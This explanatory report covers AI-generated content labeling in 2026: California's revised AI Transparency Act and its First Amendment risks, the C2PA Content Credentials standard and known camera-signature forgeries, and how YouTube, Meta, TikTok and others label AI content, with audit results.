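The United States has no federal law requiring labels on AI-generated content, so states have written their own. California's AI Transparency Act began in 2024 as Senate Bill 942. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes the state's plan as marking all AI output as "fake", marking much genuine content as "real", and displaying both kinds of mark online. The plan sets separate duties and starting dates for makers of AI generators, camera makers and platforms.

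The legislature rewrote the Act about two months after it took effect. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1000, which applied immediately, and AB 2713, which revised the platforms' duty before it took effect. The original Act covered only generators with more than a million monthly users and required them to offer an optional visible label. The new text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, drops both the user threshold and the label requirement, so every image, video or audio generator open to the public in California now has to add a hidden mark.

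| Date | Who must comply | Main duty | Has the date moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Generators with over a million monthly users | Hidden mark and free detector | Yes, from 1 January 2026 |
| 30 September 2026 | All publicly accessible generators | The same, as revised | New |
| 1 January 2027 | Large platforms | Detect, display and preserve provenance data | No |
| 1 January 2027 | Websites offering AI models for download | Not knowingly offer models that omit the hidden mark | No |
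| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Hidden mark, on by default, in new devices | No |
| 1 January 2029 | Generators designed mainly as assistive technology | Their exemption ends | New |

The postponement to August 2026 gave California and the EU the same starting date. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes three chairs of the EU code's drafting group, who said that California's and the EU's marking and detection rules were aligned.

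### What the hidden mark must contain

The mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. The mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

California requires no mark for eight "minor modifications", including cropping, resizing, sharpening and color changes. Software can apply a fixed list more easily than the EU's test, which depends on whether an edit changes the meaning. But the list also exempts some edits that do change a picture's meaning. For example, California would not require a mark if an AI tool cropped a building contractor out of a photo of the mayor at dinner.

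The Act's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but its marking and detection duties do not cover text, so an AI-invented quotation from a mayor needs no mark under California law. The Assembly committee noted progress on standards for watermarking images and video but found the right approach to text "far less clear".

### Why the visible label disappeared

The optional label would have done little about the fake confession, because its maker would have declined it. Senator Becker, who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, argued that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. TechNet, which supported the change, called visible labeling requirements "unfeasible". The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is still the most accessible way for people to learn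 quickly where content came from.

Becker's concern also applies to the notices that platforms must show from January, since viewers may assume that a video without a notice is ordinary footage. Removing the generator's label does not avoid this problem, and it leaves honest users without a guaranteed way to label their work.

Disability Rights California warned that a mark on an AI voice used by someone with a condition such as ALS could misrepresent the person's own words as synthetic or reveal their disability. The legislature exempted assistive technology until 2029 and set a $50,000 penalty for companies that falsely claim the exemption. After the exemption ends, the mark must state whether the system is mainly assistive. If a mayor with ALS recorded a speech with an AI voice, the mark would help explain why the voice is synthetic, but it could also reveal the disability to anyone who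 read it.

### Detectors, licenses and penalties

Each provider must offer a free detector that accepts an uploaded file or a link and reports any information it finds about the system that made the content. The detector must not reveal personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. A provider can also send users to another company's detector if that detector reads the provider's marks. This makes compliance cheaper for the small companies that SB 1000 brought under the Act.

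The original Act required a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer had disabled the hidden mark, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Under SB 1000, the provider has 72 hours to end the customer's authorization or send a warning. A warned customer has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the customer does neither, or sends no report, the provider must inform the Attorney General.

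Providers need not monitor their customers, and the procedure applies only to customers they can identify. It therefore does little to stop someone who downloads a model anonymously and removes the marking function. The ban on hosting models without that function may make such versions harder to find from January. The ban goes further than the EU's rules, but it covers only websites whose operators know they are offering such models.

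The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of noncompliance counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation per day, a provider that ignored one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million. That is a small sum for Google but could bankrupt a start-up. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, but private individuals cannot.

The headline of Gonzalez (2026), *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, suggests that missing detectors were an early compliance problem. Indicator found no dedicated public detector at seven of the 13 companies it examined. No enforcement action was publicly known by early December 2026, although a suit by a city or county might attract little attention. SB 1000 ends any earlier suit over conduct that the revised Act permits, which protects companies that offered no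 visible label in August but not those that offered no detector.

### The mayor's video before and after January 2027

Suppose someone posts the fake confession in December 2026. The law requires the company that provides the generator to put a hidden mark in the file, but the platform can ignore the mark or delete it while compressing the video. A reporter who obtained the original file could still check it with that company's free detector.

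From 1 January, the platform must look for provenance data. AB 2713 (also reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) requires an interface that reliably indicates whether this data identifies a video as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or recorded by a camera. The platform must make the name of the generator or camera "clearly and conspicuously available". Unlike China's standard, the law does not specify wording, size or position. A platform might argue that an icon that opens a panel is enough, but many viewers would never open the panel.

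Platforms must also avoid knowingly stripping the data, as far as technically feasible. The 2025 version covered uploading and distribution, and AB 2713 added downloads, so a neighbor who saves the confession and reposts it elsewhere should pass on the mark. The duty applies to content "distributed on" a platform, so it should also cover a video posted in December that is still circulating in January, unless the platform has already deleted the data.

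Besides social media, the duty covers large search engines, file-sharing sites and mass-messaging services, but platforms need only act on data that follows, or works with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Platforms don't have to look for a company's own watermark if it doesn't meet this condition, even though the watermark may survive a screen recording.

Becker proposed SB 1000 partly because the original Act let generators use marks that platforms would not have to read. Generators must now follow "widely recognized industry standards", which should bring their duty closer to the platforms' duty. The wording of the two duties still differs, so a company could use a mark that the industry recognizes but no standards body has adopted.

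The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the new protections, but that ban, in AB 2713, binds only large platforms. Unlike China's rules, the AI Transparency Act does not forbid the forger to remove the mark. The mayor may have better recourse under California's impersonation laws, which the governor's package updated to address deepfakes.

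The 2028 rule requires new devices to embed the mark by default, although users can turn it off. The rule could help a reporter who had filmed a genuine confession, but it covers only devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, so it will not apply to most phones in use that year.

### Compelled speech and the election deepfake cases

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it, so a required warning label can be unconstitutional even if it is accurate. Two California laws on election deepfakes have already failed in court.

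The first case began with a satirical video by Christopher Kohls, in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". Kohls had labeled it a parody. He sued over AB 2839, which banned deceptive digital media showing candidates or elected officials saying things they had not said, if the content was likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. The law allowed parody only with a disclaimer in a prescribed format.

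In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839. It found that the law singled out political subjects, punished damaging falsehoods but not flattering ones, and treated ordinary speakers more harshly than candidates and broadcasters. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. It accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but held that California could have protected them with narrower measures.

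The disclaimer requirement also failed in court. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, quotes the court as finding that the disclaimer would "kill the joke" and impose an undue burden. The lawyers add that the required text was too large to fit on his videos.

The same judge struck down AB 2655, which would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed in September 2025. In a brief filed in March 2026, the law's opponents relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

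In September 2026 a federal judge reached a similar result, finding Montana's disclaimer rule for AI content in negative political advertisements likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). Like AB 2839, the Montana law applied only to unfavorable content.

### Could the Transparency Act survive a challenge?

The AI Transparency Act avoids several of the features that led a court to strike down AB 2839. It covers images of any subject, whether flattering or damaging. The marking duty falls on the company behind the generator, and a hidden mark would not change what viewers of Kohls's parody see. The Supreme Court has also allowed governments to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial advertising since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), unless they are unjustified or unduly burdensome.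 The name of a generator and the time it made a file are factual, but a file is not an advertisement, and courts might not extend the rule to AI-generated files.

A ruling on another California law offers some support. xAI challenged a requirement that AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and a district court refused to block it. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the ruling.

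Opponents could reply that forcing a company to write a statement into a file is still compelled speech, even if few people read it. This objection is stronger against the display duty, because platforms must show viewers the hidden data. A parody of the mayor would then appear beside the name of the generator that made it. The notice would come from the platform rather than the satirist, so it would interfere with the parody less than a disclaimer inside the video, but platforms could object to displaying it. The marking duty therefore seems safer from constitutional challenge than the display duty. Deleting the optional visible label probably made little constitutional difference, since users had always been free to decline it.

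Rules for advertisements differ in that they depend on how someone uses the content. New York requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", AI-made people who do not resemble any identifiable person. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, compare this law with SB 1050, a California bill that would also cover audio-only advertisements. Both call for a disclosure that consumers can see or hear without a tool. Because they regulate commercial advertising, they fit *Zauderer* better than a rule for political satire does. Neither would cover the mayor's video, which shows a recognizable person and is not a commercial advertisement.

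### Pressure from Washington

California is expanding its rules while the federal government favors a lighter approach. In late September 2026, as the governor considered the new bills, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed industry self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had already required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

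Neither step cancels a state law. That would require Congress to pass a statute overriding it, or a court to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Section 230 is one possible basis for challenging the platform duty in court, though displaying data already in a file is a much smaller demand than removing a post.

If the federal government overrode the Act, many hidden marks would probably remain, because companies that sell generators in Europe must add them anyway. But EU law has no direct equivalent of the platform duty, so platforms in California could go back to ignoring the marks.

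## C2PA: signed records of where a file came from

California's requirement for platforms covers provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications, and the EU's code of practice calls for providers to use digitally signed metadata. The code does not name a technology, but IPTC considers C2PA the only one that fits the code's description. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. The coalition calls its signed records Content Credentials.

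### How software makes and checks a record

A Content Credential is a signed list of statements about a file. C2PA (2025) describes its parts. A camera, editing program or AI generator puts them together as follows:

1. It writes "assertions", which are statements about the file. One of them must list actions, such as "created" or "edited".
2. It calculates a hash of the file and stores it as another assertion. Any change to the file produces a different hash, which ties the record to one exact version.
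3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. If anyone later changes the claim or an assertion, the signature no longer matches.
4. It attaches a certificate, which links the signature to the signer, and if possible a time-stamp from an independent service.

The certificates use the same technology as those of secure websites. C2PA keeps a "trust list" of companies that may issue them, and only products that pass its conformance program can get a certificate. When a certificate expires, a record signed with it becomes invalid unless it has a time-stamp. A camera with no internet connection can still sign a photo, and other software can add the time-stamp later if the certificate has not expired.

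Under the current rules, only hardware and software products can sign the record itself (IPTC, 2026). A signature on a news photo therefore identifies a camera or an editing program, not a newspaper. To add its name, the newspaper needs a second certificate under an extension to the standard. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, but a listing does not mean that a publisher's reporting is accurate.

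Anyone can upload a file to a free website to check its record. The software verifies the signature and the time-stamp and checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It then checks the assertions and any earlier records, recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the stored one.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains the possible results. "Trusted" means the record is intact and the signer is on the trust list. "Valid" means the record is intact but the signer may not be on the list. A forger who signs a false record with a homemade certificate could therefore still get "valid", which many people would find reassuring. If the file has no record, the site reports that it found no Content Credentials.

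### A photograph with an AI-made sky

Suppose a reporter photographs the mayor with a building contractor outside the town hall. The reporter crops the picture, saves it, and then uses AI to replace the gray sky with a blue one. If the camera and the editing program both support C2PA, each step adds a record:

| Step | Signer | Actions in the new record | Stated source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the photo | Camera | Created | Camera |
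| Cropping | Editing program | Opened, cropped | Human edit |
| Replacing the sky | Editing program | Opened, edited | Composite that includes AI-generated material |

Each edit changes the file, so each new record needs a new hash. The editing program checks the previous record, saves the result of that check and lists the earlier version as the "parent" of the new one. Someone who opens the finished picture can see that it came from a camera, that a person cropped it and that AI changed it.

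The last record can also state where AI changed the picture. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) recommends storing the coordinates of the altered area, so that a viewer's software could draw a box around the sky. For a video, the record can give the start and end times of the altered part. Recording the location is optional, because some editing tools cannot tell exactly which area they changed. Without the coordinates, viewers learn only that AI altered something, not whether it was the sky or the contractor's face.

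The finished file usually does not contain the original photo. A viewer can therefore confirm that the editing program checked the camera's record but cannot repeat the whole check, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. To confirm that the contractor was in the picture, an investigator would need the reporter's original file.

The record of a fully AI-generated picture is shorter, with one "created" action that gives the time, the generator's name and version, and a source type for AI-generated media. This covers much of what California requires in a hidden mark. Version 2.4 of the specification, current as of July 2026, also includes an AI disclosure field. The field must give the type of model and can add the model's name and how closely a person supervised the work.

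Generators can also store the user's prompt in the record. If the maker of the fake confession asked for a mayor who admits to a bribe and left the record in place, the stored prompt would be strong evidence of intent. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and advises developers to get the user's consent before storing them.

### Screenshots and lost records

A screenshot of the reporter's picture is a new file with no record. Re-saving the picture in a program that does not support C2PA usually also produces a file with no record. If the program keeps the old record but changes the file, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. Even harmless resizing can cause this, and social media platforms routinely resize pictures. An editing program that supports C2PA can start a new record for the screenshot, but it cannot restore the missing history by itself.

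If someone stored a copy of the lost record in an online database, checking software can find it using a watermark or a fingerprint. The watermark holds an identifier, which the software extracts from the screenshot and sends to the database to retrieve the record. With a fingerprint, the software searches the database for a similar fingerprint.

Fingerprint searches return near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. The recovered hash belongs to the original file, so it will not match a screenshot of it. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail with each record so people can check whether the database returned the right picture.

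There is no central database. Most watermarks are proprietary because publishing the method would help people remove them. The specification requires verification software to query every registered watermark system in turn. Adobe's TrustMark is an open alternative, but IPTC considers it useful only against accidental loss, since anyone can study how to reverse it.

### Who writes, keeps and shows the records

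A company can belong to C2PA without writing, preserving or showing records. In July 2026 the steering committee included Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony and Truepic. TikTok joined on 27 July. Twitter, now X, had joined in 2021, according to C2PA's *News*, but was not on IPTC's list of committee members.

In February, C2PA (2026) stated that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That figure probably includes many members of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a community that Adobe founded to promote the technology. By 14 May, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance program, which opened in June 2025. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Products can use the standard without passing, but other companies' software may not recognize their records.

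IPTC's July overview lists these products and organizations among those that write records:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI generators | Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Editing software | Photoshop, Lightroom, Premiere |
| Phones | Google Pixel; Samsung Galaxy S25, for AI-edited images |
| Cameras | Certain models from Canon, Leica, Nikon and Sony |
| News organizations | France Télévisions, for its daily news broadcast |

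The Leica and Nikon cameras use older versions of the standard. C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026, and checking tools are not required to accept it, so a genuine photo can pass in one tool but not in another. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* reports that the British government announced a trial of the standard on some of its own content in October 2026.

Preserving records is harder than writing them. News websites often strip metadata automatically and produce several sizes of each picture, each of which needs its own signature. LinkedIn shows a "cr" pin on pictures with a valid record, and clicking it shows the tool and the certificate's owner. But LinkedIn removes the record from the copy it displays, so a user who downloads that copy cannot check it elsewhere.

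Most people never see the records. Browsers show them only if the user installs an extension. YouTube uses them to tell viewers that a video was "captured with a camera", and TikTok uses them to label AI-generated uploads. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labeled more than 3 billion items, but this total combines Content Credentials with watermarks and labels added by creators. Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. California's new duty should change this from January, at least for the state's residents.

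### The simpler field that Meta AI uses

Meta joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, but in March 2026 its image generator, Meta AI, was still using IPTC's plain Digital Source Type field. The field labels a picture as AI-generated in the same terms as C2PA records, but it has no signature or hash, so anyone can change it from "AI-generated" to "taken with a camera".

A signature is more useful for showing that footage came from a camera than for warning that a file is AI-generated. A forger who would falsify an unsigned AI label can delete a signed one instead. But a reporter who needs to show that footage came from a camera can't rely on an unsigned record, because anyone can edit it.

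Using two formats also causes confusion. IPTC concluded from Indicator's March test that Instagram read the plain field but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but recognized only OpenAI's C2PA records, because Google used a more complex version. IPTC recommends that generators write both formats, which would take little effort and work on more platforms.

### Signing at the moment of capture

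A record is most useful as evidence if it begins in the camera, before anyone can edit the picture. Even then, it shows only how the picture was made. A camera can sign a photo of a screen showing a deepfake, or of an actor who looks like the mayor. Someone can also caption a genuine photo from 2019 as last week's meeting. C2PA acknowledges this limit and presents the records as an addition to fact-checking and forensic detection.

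Camera makers can rule out some of these tricks. Sony's cameras record information that helps show whether the subject was a real three-dimensional scene or a flat screen. However, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that the company does not verify whether a photo shows what people claim it shows. As of December 2026 the service covered still images but not video, so it could not have authenticated a filmed confession.

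Apple introduced a separate system in September with the iPhone 18 Pro. In an optional "Reference" mode, the main camera signs the data from its sensor, and Apple's servers turn the data into a reference image that nobody can alter. Viewers can compare the reference image with the edited photo. Apple (2026) said that at launch, users in the EU would be able to view reference images but not take them, and the feature would not be available in China because of regulatory requirements. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*, based on a test version, found that the system did not use C2PA. If that is still true, software that reads only Content Credentials will not recognize Apple's proof.

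### Cameras that signed false pictures

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Within days, a photographer showed that the camera could put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September, suspended the service and later revoked all its certificates.

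The revocation also affected honest users. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that photographers could no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures as proof of origin. It did not fully solve the problem either, because a revoked certificate offers no protection if the viewer's software still accepts it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the checking tools had to change too.

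A year later, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that people could forge records from Google's Pixel phones, whose camera app has C2PA's highest current security rating. YouTube had described one of Buchanan's fakes as "captured with a camera".

The forgers in the Nikon and Pixel cases obtained valid signatures without breaking any cryptography. C2PA says in its FAQs that forging a record is infeasible because it would require breaking modern cryptography, but that is true only of changing a record after a product has signed it. C2PA's best reply is that it can exclude a faulty product while the rest of the system keeps working. But excluding a popular phone would cast doubt on millions of genuine pictures, so the companies involved have a strong reason to hesitate. A court or newsroom should treat a camera's signature as good evidence and still ask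 for the original file and a witness.

### Sources, witnesses and small publishers

C2PA records can expose people who never used AI. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker wants to anonymously send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. Her editing software supports C2PA, and she gave it her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software puts those details in the record, the footage could reveal who she is.

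C2PA replies that its core standard does not name individuals and that publishers can redact sensitive details. Yet a time, a place and a camera model may be enough to identify a witness. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that products may override C2PA's privacy safeguards. It also notes that C2PA's own analysis of potential harms includes people losing control of their personal information.

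IPTC says few tools support redaction properly so far. It advises news organizations to delete the existing records before publication and sign a new one that contains only what they are willing to vouch for. If a clerk secretly filmed the mayor accepting a bribe, deleting the records would protect the clerk, but readers would have to trust the newspaper about where the footage came from.

A clerk who posted the footage directly would face a harder choice, because keeping the record could reveal their identity and deleting it could make people doubt the video. C2PA advises viewers to be cautious about content without a record, and IPTC hopes that a missing record will eventually be a warning sign. That would put pressure on witnesses to give up some anonymity.

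Publishers also have to pay to take part, although the standard is free and the Content Authenticity Initiative offers open-source tools. A certificate for a publisher's identity costs from several hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, according to IPTC, and most of the expense is connecting the signing system to the newsroom's software. IPTC knew of only one commercial product with built-in support for the method it recommends. An individual photographer, by comparison, pays Sony $24.99 a year for signing. A local paper might manage the certificate but not the technical work, so its genuine reports could lack the proof of origin that a national broadcaster's reports carry.

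### When a record and a watermark disagree

The EU's code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark, and the two can conflict. Suppose someone generates a picture of a mayor, takes a screenshot and adjusts the colors in an editing program that supports C2PA. The program may write a valid record that mentions only human edits, even though the picture still contains the generator's watermark. A C2PA check would not reveal the contradiction, because it does not examine the picture itself for signs of AI.

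A genuine photo can also be mistaken for a fake. In September, Apple announced that it would add Google's SynthID watermark to most edited images later in the year. If a reporter used an AI tool to remove litter from a genuine photo of the mayor and the contractor, the edited photo might carry an AI watermark. The mayor could point to the watermark and call the whole meeting fake. If the reporter had taken the photo in Reference mode, anyone could compare the two versions and see that only the litter was missing.

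One of the signals can also be wrong, because of a false positive or a forged watermark. Checking tools should therefore show both results instead of combining them into a single verdict. They should also show whether the watermark covers the whole picture or only part of it, if they can detect this.

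## What platforms label: policies and audits

Outside China and India, large platforms still mostly decide for themselves when to tell viewers that a video is AI-generated. YouTube, TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, all require uploaders to declare realistic AI content. They also add some labels automatically and can penalize people who hide their use of AI.

### What uploaders must declare

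The mayor's fake confession closely resembles an example in YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, which requires creators to disclose a video that shows a public figure admitting to a theft if they never made that admission. Creators must also disclose altered footage of real events or places, realistic scenes that never happened, and AI-generated music that is the main focus of a video. They don't have to disclose cartoons, beauty filters, color changes or dubbing in a clone of their own voice. A mayor could therefore post a speech dubbed in his own cloned voice without disclosing it, even though EU law requires the company behind the voice generator to mark the file.

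Meta used to require labels only on realistic video and audio. On 2 December 2026 it extended the requirement to AI-generated images that someone could reasonably mistake for real photos, according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026). Minor edits and clearly stylized content, such as animation, need no label.

TikTok's rule also covers realistic edits made without AI. Its Community Guidelines, as quoted by the archiving site ConductAtlas, also ban AI-generated content that misleads people about matters of public importance or harms individuals. TikTok could therefore remove the fake confession even if the uploader had labeled it.

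| Platform | Uploaders must declare | The platform looks for | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | Output of its own AI tools, C2PA records, other signs of AI | A label the creator cannot remove, removal of the video, loss of advertising income |
| Meta | Photorealistic images and video, realistic audio | Output of its own AI tools, C2PA and IPTC metadata | No recommendations for the post or, after repeated violations, the account |
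| TikTok | Realistic people or scenes made with AI or editing | Output of its own AI tools, C2PA records | Removal of the video |

TikTok began threatening to remove undeclared videos in August 2023, when Tubefilter (2023) reported a warning on the app's upload screen. It began reading C2PA records in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). LinkedIn and Pinterest also promised to label AI content and read metadata to find it. LinkedIn lets users report a post as "Seems like AI slop", according to Gamble in *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*. These user reports concern a post's quality as much as its origin.

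YouTube and Instagram promise that a label will not by itself reduce a post's reach. This matters because creators who expect to lose viewers have a reason to hide their use of AI. Gamble reports that Snapchat no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its feed of short videos, which gives creators such a reason.

### YouTube labels some videos without being told

YouTube began labeling AI content in 2024 and at first relied mainly on creators' disclosures. In May 2026 it started labeling videos automatically if the creator had not answered the question about AI use and YouTube's systems detected significant photorealistic AI content. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) also describes new, more prominent positions for the label, directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts. Previously, only videos on sensitive subjects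 such as health or news had a prominent label, according to Quartz (2026). Labels for cartoons and slightly altered content remain in the expanded description, which viewers have to open.

Because YouTube no longer relies only on metadata, it may recognize a screen recording of the mayor's video that has lost its metadata. The announcement includes no accuracy figures, however. Creators who think an automatic label is wrong can usually remove it by answering "No" to the question about AI use. This lets a reporter quickly correct a label on a genuine recording, but a forger can remove an accurate label the same way.

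YouTube makes the label permanent if its own tools generated the video, if a C2PA record identifies it as AI-generated, or if staff have reviewed it. A screen recording of a video made with another company's generator would probably meet none of these conditions until someone reported it. YouTube penalizes only creators who "consistently" fail to disclose, so a person who uploads a single fake may not face a penalty.

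### Meta and the photographers

Meta's first automatic labels caused trouble for people who posted real photographs. In May 2024, Meta began adding the words "Made with AI" to posts whose metadata contained a sign of AI use, which editing programs can insert even when a photographer uses an AI tool for a small correction. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta submitted, acknowledges that the label appeared on content with only minor AI edits and surprised many creators.

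Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers both generated and edited content. The new label was less accusatory but also less informative, because viewers could no longer tell from it whether AI had made the whole picture. In September 2024 Meta announced a second change, to make the label better reflect how much AI the creator had used, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). According to a later Meta help page, "AI info" appears on the post if the metadata indicates that AI created the content. If the metadata indicates only that AI modified the content, viewers have to open a menu to find out.

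Putting the label in the menu spares photographers a misleading notice on their posts, but it can also hide a serious forgery. If someone used AI to add an envelope of cash to a real photo of the mayor, the metadata might describe the picture as modified, in which case the post itself would carry no notice. The December rule requires the uploader to label such a picture, but a forger is unlikely to comply.

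Few people seek out the details even when they can see a label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that Instagram displayed the "AI info" label more than a trillion times in 29 days in October 2024. Users tapped or otherwise interacted with it just over 60 million times, or about once per 17,000 displays. Information that appears only in a menu probably reaches even fewer people.

### Limits on reach since December

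Under Meta's new penalty, if Instagram detects realistic AI content without a label, it stops recommending the post to people who don't follow the account and notifies the creator. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that the creator can restore the post's eligibility by adding a label or winning an appeal. Followers can still see the post in the meantime. The penalty hurts influencers who depend on recommendations, but it matters less to someone who wants to deceive one town and already has followers there.

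Meta used the same approach earlier in the year for accounts built around an AI-generated person. Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label in May and said it would not affect recommendations. It later said it would stop recommending these accounts unless they adopted a new label, "AI-generated profile", according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

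Stricter enforcement also makes mistakes more harmful. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives. In 2024, a false label mainly embarrassed the photographer who received it. Now, if Instagram mistakes a reporter's genuine recording of the mayor for AI, it stops recommending the recording until a reviewer corrects the error. KBY Technologies cites a report that most reviews should take no more than a few days, which could be too long just before an election.

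Two new features may prevent some of these errors. Before a user publishes a post, Instagram now shows any sign of AI in the file and, where possible, the tool that added it. A photographer can then see that an editing program has marked a real photo. Instagram also adds a "camera capture" label to photos and videos taken with its in-app camera. A reporter who filmed the mayor with the phone's ordinary camera would not get this label, and Instagram warns that a missing label does not mean a post is AI-generated.

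### A fake war video that went unlabeled

A case from June 2025 shows how a popular fake can get past every part of Meta's system. During the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted a video of ruined buildings in Haifa. The news agency AFP had found a very similar video to be AI-generated. The post received more than 700,000 views, according to *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

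Six users reported the video nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritize it for human review. A separate system sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. After the Board took up the case, Meta argued that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. The Board ruled that Meta should have added its stronger "High Risk AI" label, which is for AI content that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter.

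At the time of the ruling, Meta could add "AI info" automatically only to still images. Videos got the label only if the uploader declared the use of AI or Meta's policy team intervened. Only that team could add the high-risk label, after a human review. The high-risk label would not have reduced the post's distribution, but users who tried to share it would have seen a warning. The Board concluded that a system so dependent on uploaders' honesty could not cope with the amount of AI-generated video. A fake about a small-town mayor would probably get even fewer reports than one about a war.

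The Board also criticized Meta for not explaining its penalties for undeclared AI content, which it applied only after repeated violations. The December rule partly answers this criticism by telling creators what they stand to lose. It does less to improve detection, which Meta's policy page still describes as based on metadata. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, citing the fake veterans and faith healers already on its platforms.

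### Two audits of automatic labels

Indicator first tested the platforms' promises in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labeled videos from its own AI tool but no others, 17 months after announcing that it would use C2PA records to recognize AI content.

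The Washington Post did a smaller test the same year. It uploaded one AI-generated video to eight platforms, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC compared the results by generator, which explains much of the variation:

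| Platform | Share labeled | Results by generator |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognized all Google and OpenAI content, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognized OpenAI and Meta content, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognized all OpenAI content, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Did not recognize Meta's content |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Recognized some of Meta's images |

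A video's chance of getting a label depended on which generator made it, so the two scores of 67% do not mean that any given video had a two-in-three chance. LinkedIn would almost certainly have labeled the mayor's video if it came from OpenAI's generator and left it unlabeled if it came from Meta's. Pinterest would not have labeled a video from Google's generator.

### Why platforms missed marked files

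The first cause was mismatched formats. Meta AI wrote the plain IPTC field instead of Content Credentials, while Google and OpenAI wrote different versions of C2PA. No platform could read all three.

Files can also lose their metadata on the way to a platform or between platforms, for example when someone reposts a picture downloaded from LinkedIn. IPTC has asked platforms to stop stripping metadata from images.

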